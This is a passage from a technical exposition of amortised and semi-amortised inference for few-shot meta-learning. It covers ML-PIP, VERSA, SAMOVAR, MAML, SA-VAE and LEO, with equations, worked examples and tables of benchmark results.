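The running example shows how much this design can do. With a prior mean and variance of 1 and a noise variance of 3, the exact posterior for the slope has

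precision = 1 + Σx²/3

mean = (1 + Σxy/3) / (1 + Σx²/3)

An encoder that outputs x² and xy for each point, and then sums them over the points, therefore provides everything needed to compute the exact posterior for any number of shots. The formulas give a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75 for the single point (1, 3), and a mean of 2.74 and a variance of 0.13 for twenty copies of that point.

Pooling with a mean loses the number of examples. The averages of x² and xy are 1 and 3 in both cases, so the network has to produce the same output for one example as for twenty. This matters for VERSA and SAMOVAR, the two image classifiers discussed below, which both average features within a class. A simple fix is to use a sum or pass the number of examples to the network as an extra input.

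### The ML-PIP objective

Let η be the weights of the inference network and q_η(φ | S, θ) the distribution it outputs for a support set S. Gordon and colleagues train η and θ together to maximise

E[ log ∫ p(y\* | x\*, φ, θ) q_η(φ | S, θ) dφ ]

where the expectation is over tasks, support sets and query points (x\*, y\*). They call the scheme ML-PIP, for meta-learning probabilistic inference for prediction. Each training step computes q from a task's support set and scores the resulting predictions on its query set. The integral rarely has a closed form, so training replaces it with an average over L samples of φ drawn from q.

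Standard amortised variational inference would instead maximise the ELBO for each task. It uses the same data to compute q and to score it, and the KL term, which penalises distance from the prior, keeps q from fitting those data too closely. ML-PIP has no KL term because scoring q on held-out query points guards against overfitting. It also never specifies a prior p(φ | θ). The inference network captures what the training tasks have in common, but not as an explicit distribution over φ.

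ML-PIP targets the predictive distribution. If q is flexible enough, the global optimum always recovers the true predictive distribution, but it recovers the true posterior only when different posteriors lead to different predictions. Suppose that every query input in the running example were x\* = 2. The correct predictive variance of 6 could come from a noise variance of 3 and a slope variance of 0.75, or from a noise variance of 6 and no uncertainty about the slope. If training also learns the noise level, and scores query points one at a time as ML-PIP does, both solutions get the same score. Varying x\* would distinguish them. Scoring several query points jointly would too, because a wrong slope produces correlated errors.

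The problem does not arise when the noise level is known. Gordon and colleagues tested this on 250 synthetic tasks, each with its own hidden mean and 5 or 10 noisy observations of it. The inference network's posteriors for new tasks closely matched the exact ones, although the network had been trained only on the quality of its predictions.

### VERSA's per-class weights

VERSA applies ML-PIP to image classification, with only the last layer's weights and biases in φ. The shared layers below turn each image into 256 features. For each class, VERSA averages the features of the support images and passes the average through a small network, which outputs a mean and a variance for every weight in that class's vector. Running this network once per class produces the whole classifier:

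q(φ | S, θ) = Π_c q(φ_c | S_c, θ)

where S_c contains only the support images of class c. The network's output size does not depend on the number of classes, so the way can change at test time. After training on 20-way, 5-shot tasks from Omniglot, VERSA still classified about 94% of images correctly among 100 classes.

The factorisation is an approximation, since in the true posterior the weights for "wolf" would depend on whether "husky" is one of the other classes. Gordon and colleagues defend it with an argument from density ratios. If all classes are equally common, an ideal softmax classifier has exp(h·w_c) proportional to the density of class c, which can be estimated without data from the other classes. They also fitted the weights without this assumption on fifty 5-way tasks with handwritten digits. With 16 features, the weights for a digit were similar whichever other digits were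 in the task. With only two features, the weights for "2" shifted in tasks that also contained "1". The approximation thus needs enough features to separate the classes.

In 2018, VERSA reached 67.4% accuracy on 5-way, 5-shot miniImageNet, 4.3 points above MAML, and processed 1,000 test tasks in 54 seconds, compared with 303 seconds for MAML. φ can also be something other than weights. In another experiment, it was a vector describing a 3D object, which a shared generator used to produce images of the object from other angles.

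Gordon and colleagues also trained the same classifier with the ELBO. On 5-way, 1-shot miniImageNet, amortised variational inference reached 44.1% and VERSA 53.4%. They attribute the difference to a tendency of variational inference to underfit small datasets, made worse by the inference network. On Omniglot they separated the two causes by also optimising q afresh for every task:

| 20-way, 1-shot Omniglot | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
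|---|---|---|
| Variational inference, one-pass network | 90.6% | 0.456 |
| Variational inference, optimised per task | 95.3% | 0.393 |
| VERSA | 97.7% | 0.079 |

Dropping the network closes two thirds of the gap in accuracy but only a sixth of the gap in log-likelihood, so most of the damage to the predicted probabilities comes from the training objective.

### Point estimates as a special case

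If q is a Dirac delta, which puts all its mass on a single value g(S), the integral disappears and the prediction becomes p(y\* | x\*, g(S), θ). The function g then generates a point estimate of the task parameters. MAML's inner loop is one choice of g.

Iakovleva, Verbeek and Alahari (2020), in *Meta-Learning with Shared Amortized Variational Inference*, place three earlier methods in this category. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Feed-Forward One-Shot Learners*, trained one network to output parameters of another from a single example. The usual name for such weight-generating networks comes from *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2017). Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Image Recognition by Predicting Parameters from Activations*, first trained a feature extractor on classes with many images, then learned to map a new class's activations to its classifier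 weights. VERSA has much the same structure, but trains all the parts together and outputs variances as well as means.

Prototypical networks, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced in 2017, belong here too, although they do not appear to generate any weights. They average the features of each class's support images into a prototype μ_c and classify a query image with features h by its distance from the prototypes. Expanding the square gives

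−½‖h − μ_c‖² = h·μ_c − ½‖μ_c‖² − ½‖h‖²

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. What remains is a linear classifier with weights w_c = μ_c and bias b_c = −½‖μ_c‖². The generator g is a plain average with no parameters of its own. (An implementation that uses the full squared distance, without the ½, has weights 2μ_c and bias −‖μ_c‖², which rescaling the features makes equivalent.)

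This classifier also corresponds to a probability model in which the features of each class follow a Gaussian with an unknown centre and identity covariance, and the prior over centres is flat. The prototype is then the most probable centre, and the network uses it as if it were the true centre. Averaging over the posterior for the centre instead would divide the logits by 1 + 1/k, where k is the number of shots. With one shot that halves them, so in a two-class task a confidence of 98% would drop to 88% (author's own calculation). The most probable class would stay the same as long as every class had the same number of shots.

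A prototypical network that trains and tests at one shot can learn this correction by shrinking its features, but it cannot adjust the correction when the number of shots changes. MAML with a tuned step size has the same weakness.

### What the word "inference" adds

Gordon and colleagues note that when g outputs a point, we can equally call g part of the model. ML-PIP is then maximum likelihood training of a predictor that has a support set among its inputs. Both descriptions give the same equations and trained weights, so we cannot choose between them by testing the predictor.

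*Amortised Inference in Neural Networks for Small-Scale Probabilistic Meta-Learning* (Ashman, Rochussen and Weller, 2023) ties the role of the inference network's weights to the training objective. With a variational objective, the weights are variational parameters, used only to approximate a posterior that the model already defines. With maximum likelihood, they become model parameters and add to the risk of overfitting the training tasks.

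Calling g "inference" is therefore informative only if a prior and a likelihood define the right answer independently of g. We can then measure how far g(S) falls short of the best value for that support set, and refine it or use a slower method instead. A network trained to maximise log p(S | φ) + log p(φ) at φ = g(S) performs approximate MAP inference in this sense. This is not true of a network trained only on query loss, whose output may differ from the MAP estimate even after perfect training.

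For example, suppose a support set leaves two slopes possible, 2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The MAP estimate is 2. The posterior mean, 0.8, gives the lowest squared query loss on average, but it describes the task worse because neither possible task has that slope. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) instead describes an amortised estimator as one that predicts the parameters a classical method would find with enough data from the same context. A few examples cannot determine those parameters, so a network trained to predict them with squared error would also output 0.8.

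### Why a distribution can collapse to a point

A network that outputs variances may still learn to set them all to zero. Take a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance σ², a query value y, and q with mean μ and variance s². If training draws only one sample of φ from q at each step, the expected loss is

[(y − μ)² + s²] / (2σ²) + constant

With one sample, the best value of s is 0, whatever the data. The ML-PIP objective is the log of an average likelihood, but training with one sample optimises the average of the log-likelihoods, which penalises any spread in φ.

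In the running example, the full posterior scores higher on the query point than the point estimate under the exact objective (−2.56 against −2.97). The ranking reverses under the expected one-sample score, which is −3.47 for the posterior and still −2.97 for the point estimate (author's own calculation).

Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, derive an identity that gives the size of the penalty:

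E_q[log p(Q | φ)] = log q(Q | S) − KL(q(φ | S) ‖ q(φ | S, Q))

where q(φ | S, Q) is q after a Bayesian update on the query set. The KL term is 0.90 in the example, which accounts for the whole difference between −2.56 and −3.47 apart from rounding. It measures how much the query data would change q. A point mass never changes, so it pays no penalty.

More samples reduce the bias, and for a Gaussian mean one can work out how many are enough. Expanding the L-sample objective around s = 0 shows that zero variance remains a local optimum unless

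L > 1 + σ²/v

where v is the true posterior variance (author's own calculation). With N support observations and a prior variance of τ², the right-hand side equals 1 + N + σ²/τ². The number of samples required thus grows with the number of shots. Even above the threshold, the learned variance will be too small until L is considerably larger.

Iakovleva and colleagues saw this happen in a synthetic test modelled on the one by Gordon and colleagues. They used 250 tasks with 5 support and 15 query observations each, a prior variance of 1, and noise standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Training with the exact integral recovered the true posterior variance. Monte Carlo training severely underestimated it with few samples and needed far more to match the exact integral's result. By the formula above, zero variance is a local optimum for any L up to 6 at all three noise levels.

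On images, VERSA used ten samples. Iakovleva and colleagues reran its code on miniImageNet and tracked the largest variance among the classifier weights. This maximum first fell below 0.001 after 4,000 of 100,000 training steps in the 5-shot setting and after 3,000 of 50,000 in the 1-shot setting. A small weight variance does not by itself show that the distribution has collapsed to a point, because the variance of a logit also depends on the scale of the features. It is the sum of h_j²s_j² over 256 features, where h_j is a feature and s_j² is the variance of its weight. This sum is a better measure of collapse than the weight variance alone.

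Hayashi and Suzuki (2020), in *Meta Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, also report that VERSA's posterior degenerates to a point. They trace the problem to a KL regulariser that makes the model ignore its latent variables, as sometimes happens in variational autoencoders. They propose varying the regulariser's strength in cycles and replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance. But VERSA's loss contains no KL term, so the Monte Carlo bias is a better explanation for its degeneration.

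### SAMOVAR's remedy

The method of Iakovleva and colleagues, SAMOVAR, keeps VERSA's classifier and replaces the Monte Carlo objective with a lower bound on it:

log p(Q | S) ≥ E[log p(Q | φ)] − KL(q(φ | S, Q) ‖ q(φ | S))

The samples of φ now come from q(φ | S, Q), which the network computes from the support and query sets together. The distribution based on the support set alone acts as the prior. Only this prior is available at test time, so predictions use it. A single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the bound, and was enough to recover the true variance in the synthetic test.

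SAMOVAR uses the same network for both distributions, with different inputs. If the distribution based on the support set collapsed to a point while the other did not, the KL term would be infinite. Both could still collapse to the same point, but only if the query examples had no effect on the network's output. Sharing is not what made the synthetic test work, however, since there the two distributions had separate parameters. On miniImageNet it did matter:

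| Same classifier, 5-way miniImageNet | 5-shot | 1-shot |
|---|---|---|
| VERSA (rerun) | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| SAMOVAR, shared network | 69.8% | 52.4% |
| SAMOVAR, separate networks | 66.6% | 50.8% |

The 95% intervals are ±0.2 to ±0.3 points. With separate networks, which had fewer hidden units to keep the total size equal, SAMOVAR did worse than the collapsed VERSA.

SAMOVAR's 1.8-point gain at five shots probably came from training, where noise in the weights and the extra labelled examples may both have regularised the network. Better uncertainty about φ is a less likely cause, because it should help most with one example per class, and SAMOVAR gained nothing there. Iakovleva and colleagues also used a larger version of the model to compare predictions from the mean classifier with averages over 10,000 sampled classifiers. Averaging added about 0.4 points at one shot and 0.1 at five. The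 benefit was larger at one shot, as expected, but too small to explain the 5-shot gain.

SAMOVAR also improved on TADAM, a deterministic classifier based on prototypes, by 1.6 points at five shots and 3.1 at one shot when both had all their optional components. SAMOVAR replaces the prototypes with generated weights and also adds a distribution, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of either change.

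SAMOVAR's variances are also not posterior variances in the strict sense. Iakovleva and colleagues found that the full KL term overwhelmed the fit to the data, and multiplied it by 0.0586 in the 5-shot experiment above. If the two distributions have equal variance s² and their means differ by Δ, the KL term is Δ²/(2s²) per weight. With a data-fit penalty proportional to s², the optimal s² is then proportional to the square root of the multiplier. Other things equal, a multiplier of 0.0586 shrinks the variance to about a quarter of the value that optimises the true bound (author's own calculation). Mean pooling distorts the variances further, since the network cannot narrow q in response to the number of examples alone.

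VERSA beat amortised variational inference by 9 points in 2018, but SAMOVAR, which is also variational, roughly matches VERSA at one shot. The earlier variational method bounded the likelihood of all the task's data under a fixed prior, whereas SAMOVAR bounds the probability of the query set given the support set and weakens the KL term. The 2018 result is therefore evidence against the earlier method's objective rather than against variational training in general.

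### Points against distributions in a wider test

Mittal, Bengio and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *In-Context Parametric Inference*. They trained transformers on 88 tasks to map a dataset to the parameters of a given model, ranging from the mean of a Gaussian to the weights of a two-layer network. Some transformers output a point, either a maximum likelihood or a MAP estimate. Others output a distribution, either a Gaussian or a more flexible one produced by a normalising flow (an invertible transformation of a Gaussian) or a diffusion model. Point estimators performed best on more tasks than distributional ones did.

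The table gives the best one-pass result of each kind on four of the harder tasks. For reference, the last column shows multi-chain Langevin sampling, which is slow and starts from scratch on each dataset.

| Task | Best point | Best distribution | Langevin sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 100 inputs (squared error) | 28.1 | 22.9 | 14.5 |
| Network regression, 25 inputs (squared error) | 96.9 | 95.7 | 80.2 |
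| Two-layer tanh classifier, 2 inputs, 5 classes (accuracy) | 89.0% | 64.7% | 87.9% |
| Two-layer ReLU classifier, 25 inputs, 5 classes (accuracy) | 61.7% | 53.0% | 63.6% |

In linear regression, distributions did better than point estimates, but even there the choice between them was not the main issue. The exact posterior also had an error of 14.5. The MAP estimate of a Gaussian posterior is its mean, which alone determines the squared error of the averaged prediction, so a perfect MAP estimator would have scored 14.5 as well. The rest of the 28.1 is error in the network's output.

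For the classifiers, slow sampling did about as well as the best point estimates or slightly better. The difficulty therefore lies in producing a good distribution over weights in a single pass, not in using a distribution at all. Mittal and colleagues suggest that redundant solutions are a major cause. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions, so the posterior has a huge number of equivalent peaks, of which a point estimator needs to find only one.

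If a simulator first draws φ and then generates a dataset from it, the true φ is known for every training dataset, so one can train q to give it a high probability. The optimal Gaussian q has exactly the posterior's mean and variance. In one of their experiments, regression with a two-layer tanh network and one input, this estimator had an error of 28.1, the same as weights drawn at random from the prior, while the MAP estimator had an error of 0.3. Flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit leaves the function unchanged. With a symmetric prior, the posterior mean of every such weight is therefore zero, so a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance describes no useful network.

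Training on simulations works better when φ has few dimensions and a clear meaning. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses it to obtain a Gaussian posterior for one target parameter from a pair of datasets, and notes that the approximation is valid only for datasets like those the simulator can produce. This restriction is weaker for point estimators and variational methods, because they need no true φ and can train on data from any source. Mittal and colleagues fitted a small network to curves from a Gaussian process. Training the maximum likelihood estimator on such curves, instead of on data simulated from the network, cut its error from 0.027 to 0.002.

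Their measures also favour point estimates in one respect, because neither the squared error of the averaged prediction nor the accuracy of a vote among sampled classifiers depends on whether the predictive variance is right. In the running example, the point estimate 1.5 and the full posterior would score the same, although the point estimate gives half the predictive variance. The results support using a point estimator when only the predicted value or label matters, but they do not show which to choose when probabilities are needed.

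Other researchers have evaluated one-pass posteriors directly, with good results. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), Reuter and colleagues trained transformers to output posterior samples for generalised linear models, Gaussian mixtures and similar models, and these samples often came close to or matched those from slow, accurate methods. These statistical models usually have far fewer parameters than a neural network, which may be enough to explain why the two sets of findings differ.

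### A one-pass posterior over every weight

Rochussen and Fortuin take on the harder case of a posterior over all the weights of a neural network. Their model, the Bayesian neural network process (BNNP), works through the layers in order instead of having a network output the posterior directly. For each layer, an inference network maps every support example to a made-up target for the layer's units and a noise level for that target. Fitting the layer's weights to these targets is a linear regression with a Gaussian prior, so the posterior over those weights given the targets can be computed exactly. The model samples weights from this posterior, uses them to compute the inputs to the next layer, and repeats.

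Each example adds its own term to the posterior precision, as in the sums for the running example, so more data automatically narrow the posterior. Processing the support set in batches, one layer at a time, also gives the same posterior as processing it all at once, a property of Bayesian updating that MAML lacks. Every layer has definite targets to fit, so the model may not need to represent all the equivalent peaks, which Rochussen and Fortuin suggest as a possible reason for its accuracy. In a test on synthetic data, the model's approximate posterior was close to the true one.

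The BNNP has an explicit prior with its own parameters, separate from the inference networks. Its training objective adds the ELBO on the support set to the ML-PIP term. Training with ML-PIP alone led to poor models of the data or to numerical failures, while training with the ELBO alone tended to get stuck near the initial prior. With both terms, the model learned priors whose sample functions looked almost identical to the training functions, including sawtooth and step functions.

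Rochussen and Fortuin compared six inference methods, using either a standard prior or a learned one, on three synthetic problems and on rainfall prediction across central Europe with the Swiss observations held back. The learned prior almost always improved predictions, but it did not make up for poor inference, and large differences between the methods remained.

A learned prior can also overfit when there are few training tasks. The 2023 forerunner by Ashman and colleagues avoided this by keeping the prior fixed and learning only how to infer. In a small preliminary experiment, it gave sensible predictions after training on a single dataset, whereas a network that learned everything by maximum likelihood did not. The BNNP allows intermediate settings, in which some weights keep a standard prior and the rest have a learned one. Learning part of the prior beat learning all of it in two problems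 with few training datasets. The best version learned 80% of the prior when predicting the age of abalone with two datasets, and half with ten datasets of gene activity in single cells.

The time the BNNP takes to infer one layer's weights grows with the cube of the number of units feeding into that layer. VERSA avoids this computation by restricting φ to the last layer. Rochussen and Fortuin present the BNNP mainly as a way to study Bayesian neural networks and as a tool for problems with few datasets.

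## Combining a learned starting point with gradient refinement

A network that outputs task parameters in one pass can produce poor parameters for a particular task, and running it again on the same support set gives the same result. Gradient steps on the task's own data can correct the error but require extra computation. Semi-amortised inference starts from a learned initial value, usually produced by a network, and refines it for each case by optimisation. Refinement can help more when more of the error comes from the network.

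### Approximation gap and amortisation gap

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the shortfall of the ELBO into two parts. Let L[q] be the ELBO for a dataset S, q the distribution that the network outputs, and q\* the best distribution in the same family for that dataset. Then

log p(S) − L[q] = (log p(S) − L[q\*]) + (L[q\*] − L[q])

The first bracket is the approximation gap. It is positive when the family does not contain the true posterior, for example when the posterior has two peaks and every member of the family has only one. The second bracket is the amortisation gap, the loss from using the shared network's output instead of q\*. Refining q within its family can shrink only the amortisation gap.

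In the running example, the previous section's mean-pooling encoder gives the same output for twenty copies of the point (1, 3) as for one. If it was trained on single examples, it outputs a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, while the true posterior for twenty copies has mean 2.74 and variance 0.13. Both distributions are Gaussian, so the approximation gap is zero, and the amortisation gap is 7.4 nats (units of natural-log probability). One gradient step of size 0.1 on the mean and the log-variance cuts the amortisation gap to 1.3 nats, and five steps cut it to 0.34 (author's own calculation). After five steps, the mean is correct to within 0.001, but the variance is still 0.35 instead of 0.13.

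Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE trains a decoder, which turns a latent vector z into an observation x such as an image, together with an encoder, which outputs an approximate posterior for z given x. To find q\*, they optimised a separate mean and variance for each image, instead of using the encoder, until the ELBO stopped improving. They estimated log p(x) with slower sampling methods. The table gives the gaps in nats per training image for Gaussian approximate posteriors with independent dimensions.

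| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, binarised (colour photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

If the optimiser stopped short of the true q\*, the real amortisation gaps are larger. They exceed the approximation gaps on the harder datasets partly because the decoder adapts to the encoder. Cremer and colleagues found that a decoder trained with Gaussian approximations has true posteriors closer to Gaussian. A small approximation gap in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that a Gaussian suits the data.

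Increasing the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortisation gap on Fashion-MNIST from 4.2 to 3.1 nats. But larger encoders overfitted. On held-out images, the ELBO of a model with a large encoder ended well below that of a model with a more flexible output distribution, although their decoders modelled the images about equally well. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for restricting the encoder's capacity to keep both encoder and decoder from overfitting.

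### When a network can close the amortisation gap

A network gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so it can match separate optimisation of every case only if cases with the same data also have the same best distribution. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, proved that, in general, only simple hierarchical models guarantee this. In such models, each observation depends only on its own latent variable and on shared parameters.

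The hierarchical model for few-shot learning has this form, with a whole support set in place of a single observation. A sufficiently good network could therefore close the gap, and any remaining gap comes from the network's capacity, inputs or training. In a hidden Markov model, by contrast, each latent variable depends on the one before it, so every observation affects each latent variable to a different degree. A network that takes only part of the sequence as input therefore cannot in general match separate optimisation. A network that takes one support set at a time would have the same problem if tasks drifted over time, each resembling the last.

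The theorem does not give the required network size. Margossian and Blei fitted a model with a 64-dimensional latent vector per image to 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images. An inference network with two hidden layers of 64 units reached the same ELBO as separate optimisation in about 25% less time. But in a smaller nonlinear model, the network sometimes failed to converge within 20,000 iterations, depending on the random seed, while separate optimisation was more robust.

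How an encoder pools its inputs can matter as much as its size. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) analyses networks that encode n examples into one latent variable. The variance part of the amortisation gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the network averages features, and in proportion to 1/n² when it averages products of features. In experiments, the fitted exponents were −0.81 and −1.75 respectively. Products help for the same reason that the encoder in the running example needs x² and xy.

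These results concern the cases the network trains on. A new task adds a generalisation error, which Margossian and Blei leave as an open question. Refinement can also reduce this error, because it uses the new task's data.

### The semi-amortised variational autoencoder

Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, trained an encoder and the refinement steps together. Let λ now stand for the parameters of q, here its mean and log-variance, instead of a curvature. The encoder has weights η and the decoder has parameters θ. Each training step of their method, SA-VAE, works as follows:

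1. Sample an observation x.
2. Run the encoder to get a starting point: λ₀ = enc(x; η).
3. Take K gradient steps on the ELBO for x: λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + α ∇λ ELBO(λₖ, θ, x).
4. Change θ and η so as to increase ELBO(λ_K, θ, x).

Step 4 has to differentiate through step 3. For a single refinement step, the chain rule gives

dELBO/dλ₀ = (I + αH) dELBO/dλ₁

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the ELBO at λ₀. This is the factor I − αH from MAML with the sign reversed, because SA-VAE climbs an objective while MAML descends a loss. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the result from λ₀ into the encoder's weights.

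An implementation needs only the product of H with a vector v, and Kim and colleagues approximate it from two gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇ELBO(λ + εv) − ∇ELBO(λ)] / ε

They set ε to 0.00001 and found that finite differences used less memory than automatic differentiation. Both gradients must use the same random samples, or sampling noise would hide the small difference between them. They also clipped large gradients, because without clipping the model came to rely on the refinement steps and the encoder produced poor starting points.

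The drawback is that training takes more computation. With K = 20 refinement steps, one update needs 20 gradients for the refinement, one for the final ELBO and at least 20 more for the Hessian-vector products. That makes at least 41 gradients, compared with one for a standard VAE (author's own count). Kim and colleagues suggest reducing the number of steps as training proceeds, because refinement matters most early on.

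They first tested the method on synthetic sequences from a known generator with a two-dimensional latent variable. With the generator fixed, only the quality of inference could differ. The table shows upper bounds on the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

| Inference method | Bound (nats) |
|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 21.77 |
| 20 gradient steps from a random start | 22.33 |
| Encoder followed by 20 gradient steps | 20.13 |
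| Estimated true value | 19.63 |

The combination removed about three quarters of the encoder's shortfall. Optimisation alone searched the same family of Gaussians but did worst, so 20 steps from a random start were not enough to find a good solution.

The text experiments addressed a different problem, posterior collapse. A powerful text decoder can predict each word from the previous ones and ignore z. The encoder then outputs the prior for every text, and the KL term of the ELBO falls to zero. Kim and colleagues trained several models on questions and answers from Yahoo. The table reports perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, and gives an upper bound on it for models with a latent variable.

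| Model | Perplexity | KL term |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without z | 61.6 | – |
| Encoder alone (VAE) | 62.5 | 0.01 |
| 20 steps from a random start | 62.9 | 0.41 |
| Encoder and 20 steps, without differentiating through them | 62.7 | 7.80 |
| SA-VAE, 20 steps | 60.4 | 7.19 |

Better inference at test time cannot explain the whole difference. When Kim and colleagues gave the ordinary VAE 40 refinement steps at test time, from a random start, it reached only 62.3. SA-VAE without any test-time steps scored 62.0 and kept a KL term of 6.65. So training through the refinement steps prevented the collapse, but SA-VAE beat the plain language model only when it also took the steps at test time. Taking more steps at test time than in training did not improve the results further.

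The gain was much smaller on Omniglot images, where collapse is less of a problem. The bound fell from 90.43 nats for the VAE to 90.05 for SA-VAE with 20 steps.

### MAML in the same scheme

Gordon and colleagues describe MAML's inner loop as semi-amortised inference, and a line-by-line comparison with SA-VAE shows how close the correspondence is:

| | SA-VAE | MAML |
|---|---|---|
| One case | An observation x | A task's support set S |
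| Starting point | Encoder output, different for each x | θ, the same for every task |
| What the steps refine | Mean and variance of a distribution | One parameter vector φ |
| Inner objective | ELBO | Log-likelihood of the support set |
| Outer objective | ELBO of the same x after K steps | Log-likelihood of the query set after K steps |
| Outer gradient | Through all K steps | Through all K steps, in full MAML |

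The main difference is that MAML's inner objective, the support loss, lacks the ELBO's KL term, which pulls q towards the prior. Replacing the distribution with a point would not by itself remove this pull. If q shrinks to a narrow peak of fixed width around φ, maximising the ELBO becomes maximising log p(S | φ) + log p(φ | θ), which is MAP estimation, whereas MAML maximises only the first term.

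Extra steps therefore improve SA-VAE's approximation but weaken MAML's implicit prior. In the running example, gradient ascent on the ELBO converges to a mean of 1.5 from any starting point if the step size is small enough, so a better start only saves time. MAML with α = 0.25 reaches 1.5 after one step, 2.5 after five and 2.9 after ten, approaching the maximum likelihood value of 3.

MAML therefore has no useful amortisation gap under its own inner objective. The best φ for that objective is the one that fits the support set most closely, so closing the gap would mean overfitting. Measuring a meaningful gap requires an explicit prior. Implicit MAML provides one through its proximal penalty, so its inner loop resembles SA-VAE's more closely than MAML's does.

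The outer objectives also differ. SA-VAE scores the refined distribution on the same observation used to refine it and relies on the KL term to guard against overfitting, whereas MAML uses held-out query examples. SA-VAE also learns a decoder that defines the likelihood and a separate encoder that only performs inference. When MAML adapts every weight, θ serves only as a starting point.

Differentiating through the gradient steps seems to matter more for SA-VAE than for MAML. First-order MAML did almost as well as full MAML on miniImageNet, while the text model's perplexity was 2.3 points worse without this differentiation. But the two shortcuts differ, because first-order MAML still uses the gradient at the adapted parameters, whereas that text model trained its encoder on the ELBO before refinement, so the encoder received no signal about what makes a good starting point for refinement.

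### Latent embedding optimisation

The most direct way to bring MAML closer to SA-VAE is to have a network compute the starting point from the support set. *Meta-Learning with Latent Embedding Optimization* (Rusu, Rao et al., 2018) does this with a method called LEO, which also takes the gradient steps in a space with far fewer dimensions than the weights.

In image classification, LEO works on features from a large network that Rusu and colleagues trained beforehand on the training classes, and φ contains only the weights of the final linear classifier. For each task, LEO does the following:

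1. An encoder processes each support example, and a second network compares the examples in pairs. Averaging its outputs by class gives a Gaussian for each class, from which LEO samples a short code z.
2. A decoder turns each code into a Gaussian over that class's weights and samples the weights from it.
3. LEO computes the classifier's loss on the support set and takes gradient steps on the codes, decoding new weights after each one.
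4. A few more gradient steps adjust the weights directly.

The outer loop trains the encoder, the comparison network and the decoder on

query loss + β KL(q(z | S) ‖ N(0, I)) + γ ‖z′ − z‖² + regularisation of the networks' weights

where z′ is the adapted code. Gradients do not flow through z′ in the third term, so this term pulls the encoder's output towards the place where adaptation ended. The better the encoder becomes at predicting the result of adaptation, the less work the gradient steps have to do.

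LEO does contain a KL term, but it is in the outer objective and applies to the code before adaptation. The inner loop still minimises the support loss alone, so LEO lacks the same part of the ELBO as MAML. Its protection against overfitting comes from the small number of steps and the restricted space. With a linear decoder D and no sampling noise, a gradient step on z changes the weights by

−α D Dᵀ ∇L

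where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the weights. The decoder therefore acts as a learned preconditioner, and D Dᵀ corresponds roughly to the covariance of a prior that allows the weights to vary in only a few directions.

Rusu and colleagues tested versions of LEO with parts removed, all on the same features. Their baseline, Meta-SGD, adapts the classifier weights directly.

| 5-way accuracy | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | tieredImageNet, 1-shot | tieredImageNet, 5-shot |
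|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SGD | 54.2% | 70.9% | 63.0% | 79.3% |
| Encoder and decoder only | 60.3% | 74.5% | 65.2% | 78.8% |
| The same, with steps on the weights | 60.6% | 76.4% | 65.7% | 80.7% |
| LEO with random starting codes | 61.0% | 77.3% | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| LEO without steps on the weights | 61.6% | 77.5% | 66.1% | 80.9% |
| Full LEO | 61.8% | 77.6% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

The intervals are ±0.3 points or less. Compared with the one-pass version, gradient steps on the codes raised accuracy by about 1 point with one example per class and by 2 to 3 points with five. The encoder averages over examples, so it may lose information from larger support sets that the gradient steps can still use.

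Rusu and colleagues conclude that both the data-dependent encoding and the latent adaptation are critical, but their results support the latent adaptation more strongly. Replacing the encoder's output with a random code from the prior lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in every column, and on miniImageNet this version still beat Meta-SGD by more than 6 points. Most of LEO's advantage over Meta-SGD therefore comes from the learned low-dimensional space, and a task-specific starting point adds comparatively little once the gradient steps run in that space.

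The decoder's geometry fits this explanation. The curvature of the loss was about a hundred times higher in code space than in weight space, so a small step on a code changed the classifier substantially. When Rusu and colleagues plotted codes from 1,000 validation tasks, the adapted codes were far from the cluster of initial ones and separated the classes better.

### Learning the update itself

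Both SA-VAE and LEO use plain gradient steps. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) instead trained a network to produce the updates, an approach they called iterative amortised inference. At every iteration, the same network takes the current λ and the gradient of the ELBO and outputs the next λ. The update rule is now the shared part, and the starting point matters less. Kim and colleagues tried a much weaker form of this by learning the step sizes in SA-VAE, but it did not significantly improve their results.

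A learned update can also use data for which no true gradient exists. Hu, Moreno and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Bayes Transductive Meta-Learning with Synthetic Gradients*, refine a task's parameters on its query images without their labels. Computing the loss gradient would require the derivative of the loss with respect to each prediction, which depends on the missing label. They train a small network to output a substitute for this derivative from the prediction alone, and backpropagate the substitute as usual. Each step is then

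λₖ₊₁ = λₖ − α [substitute gradient of the query loss + ∇λ KL(q ‖ p(φ | θ))]

The support set provides only the starting point, which is the average features of each class scaled by a learned vector. Every step includes the KL term that MAML lacks. The outer loop trains the substitute gradient only to improve the final result, so it need not resemble the true gradient.

Hu and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ones on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, another few-shot image benchmark, with a significant improvement in the 1-shot setting. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL term or the learned update, because the method also uses information from the other query images, which is unavailable to methods that predict each query image separately.

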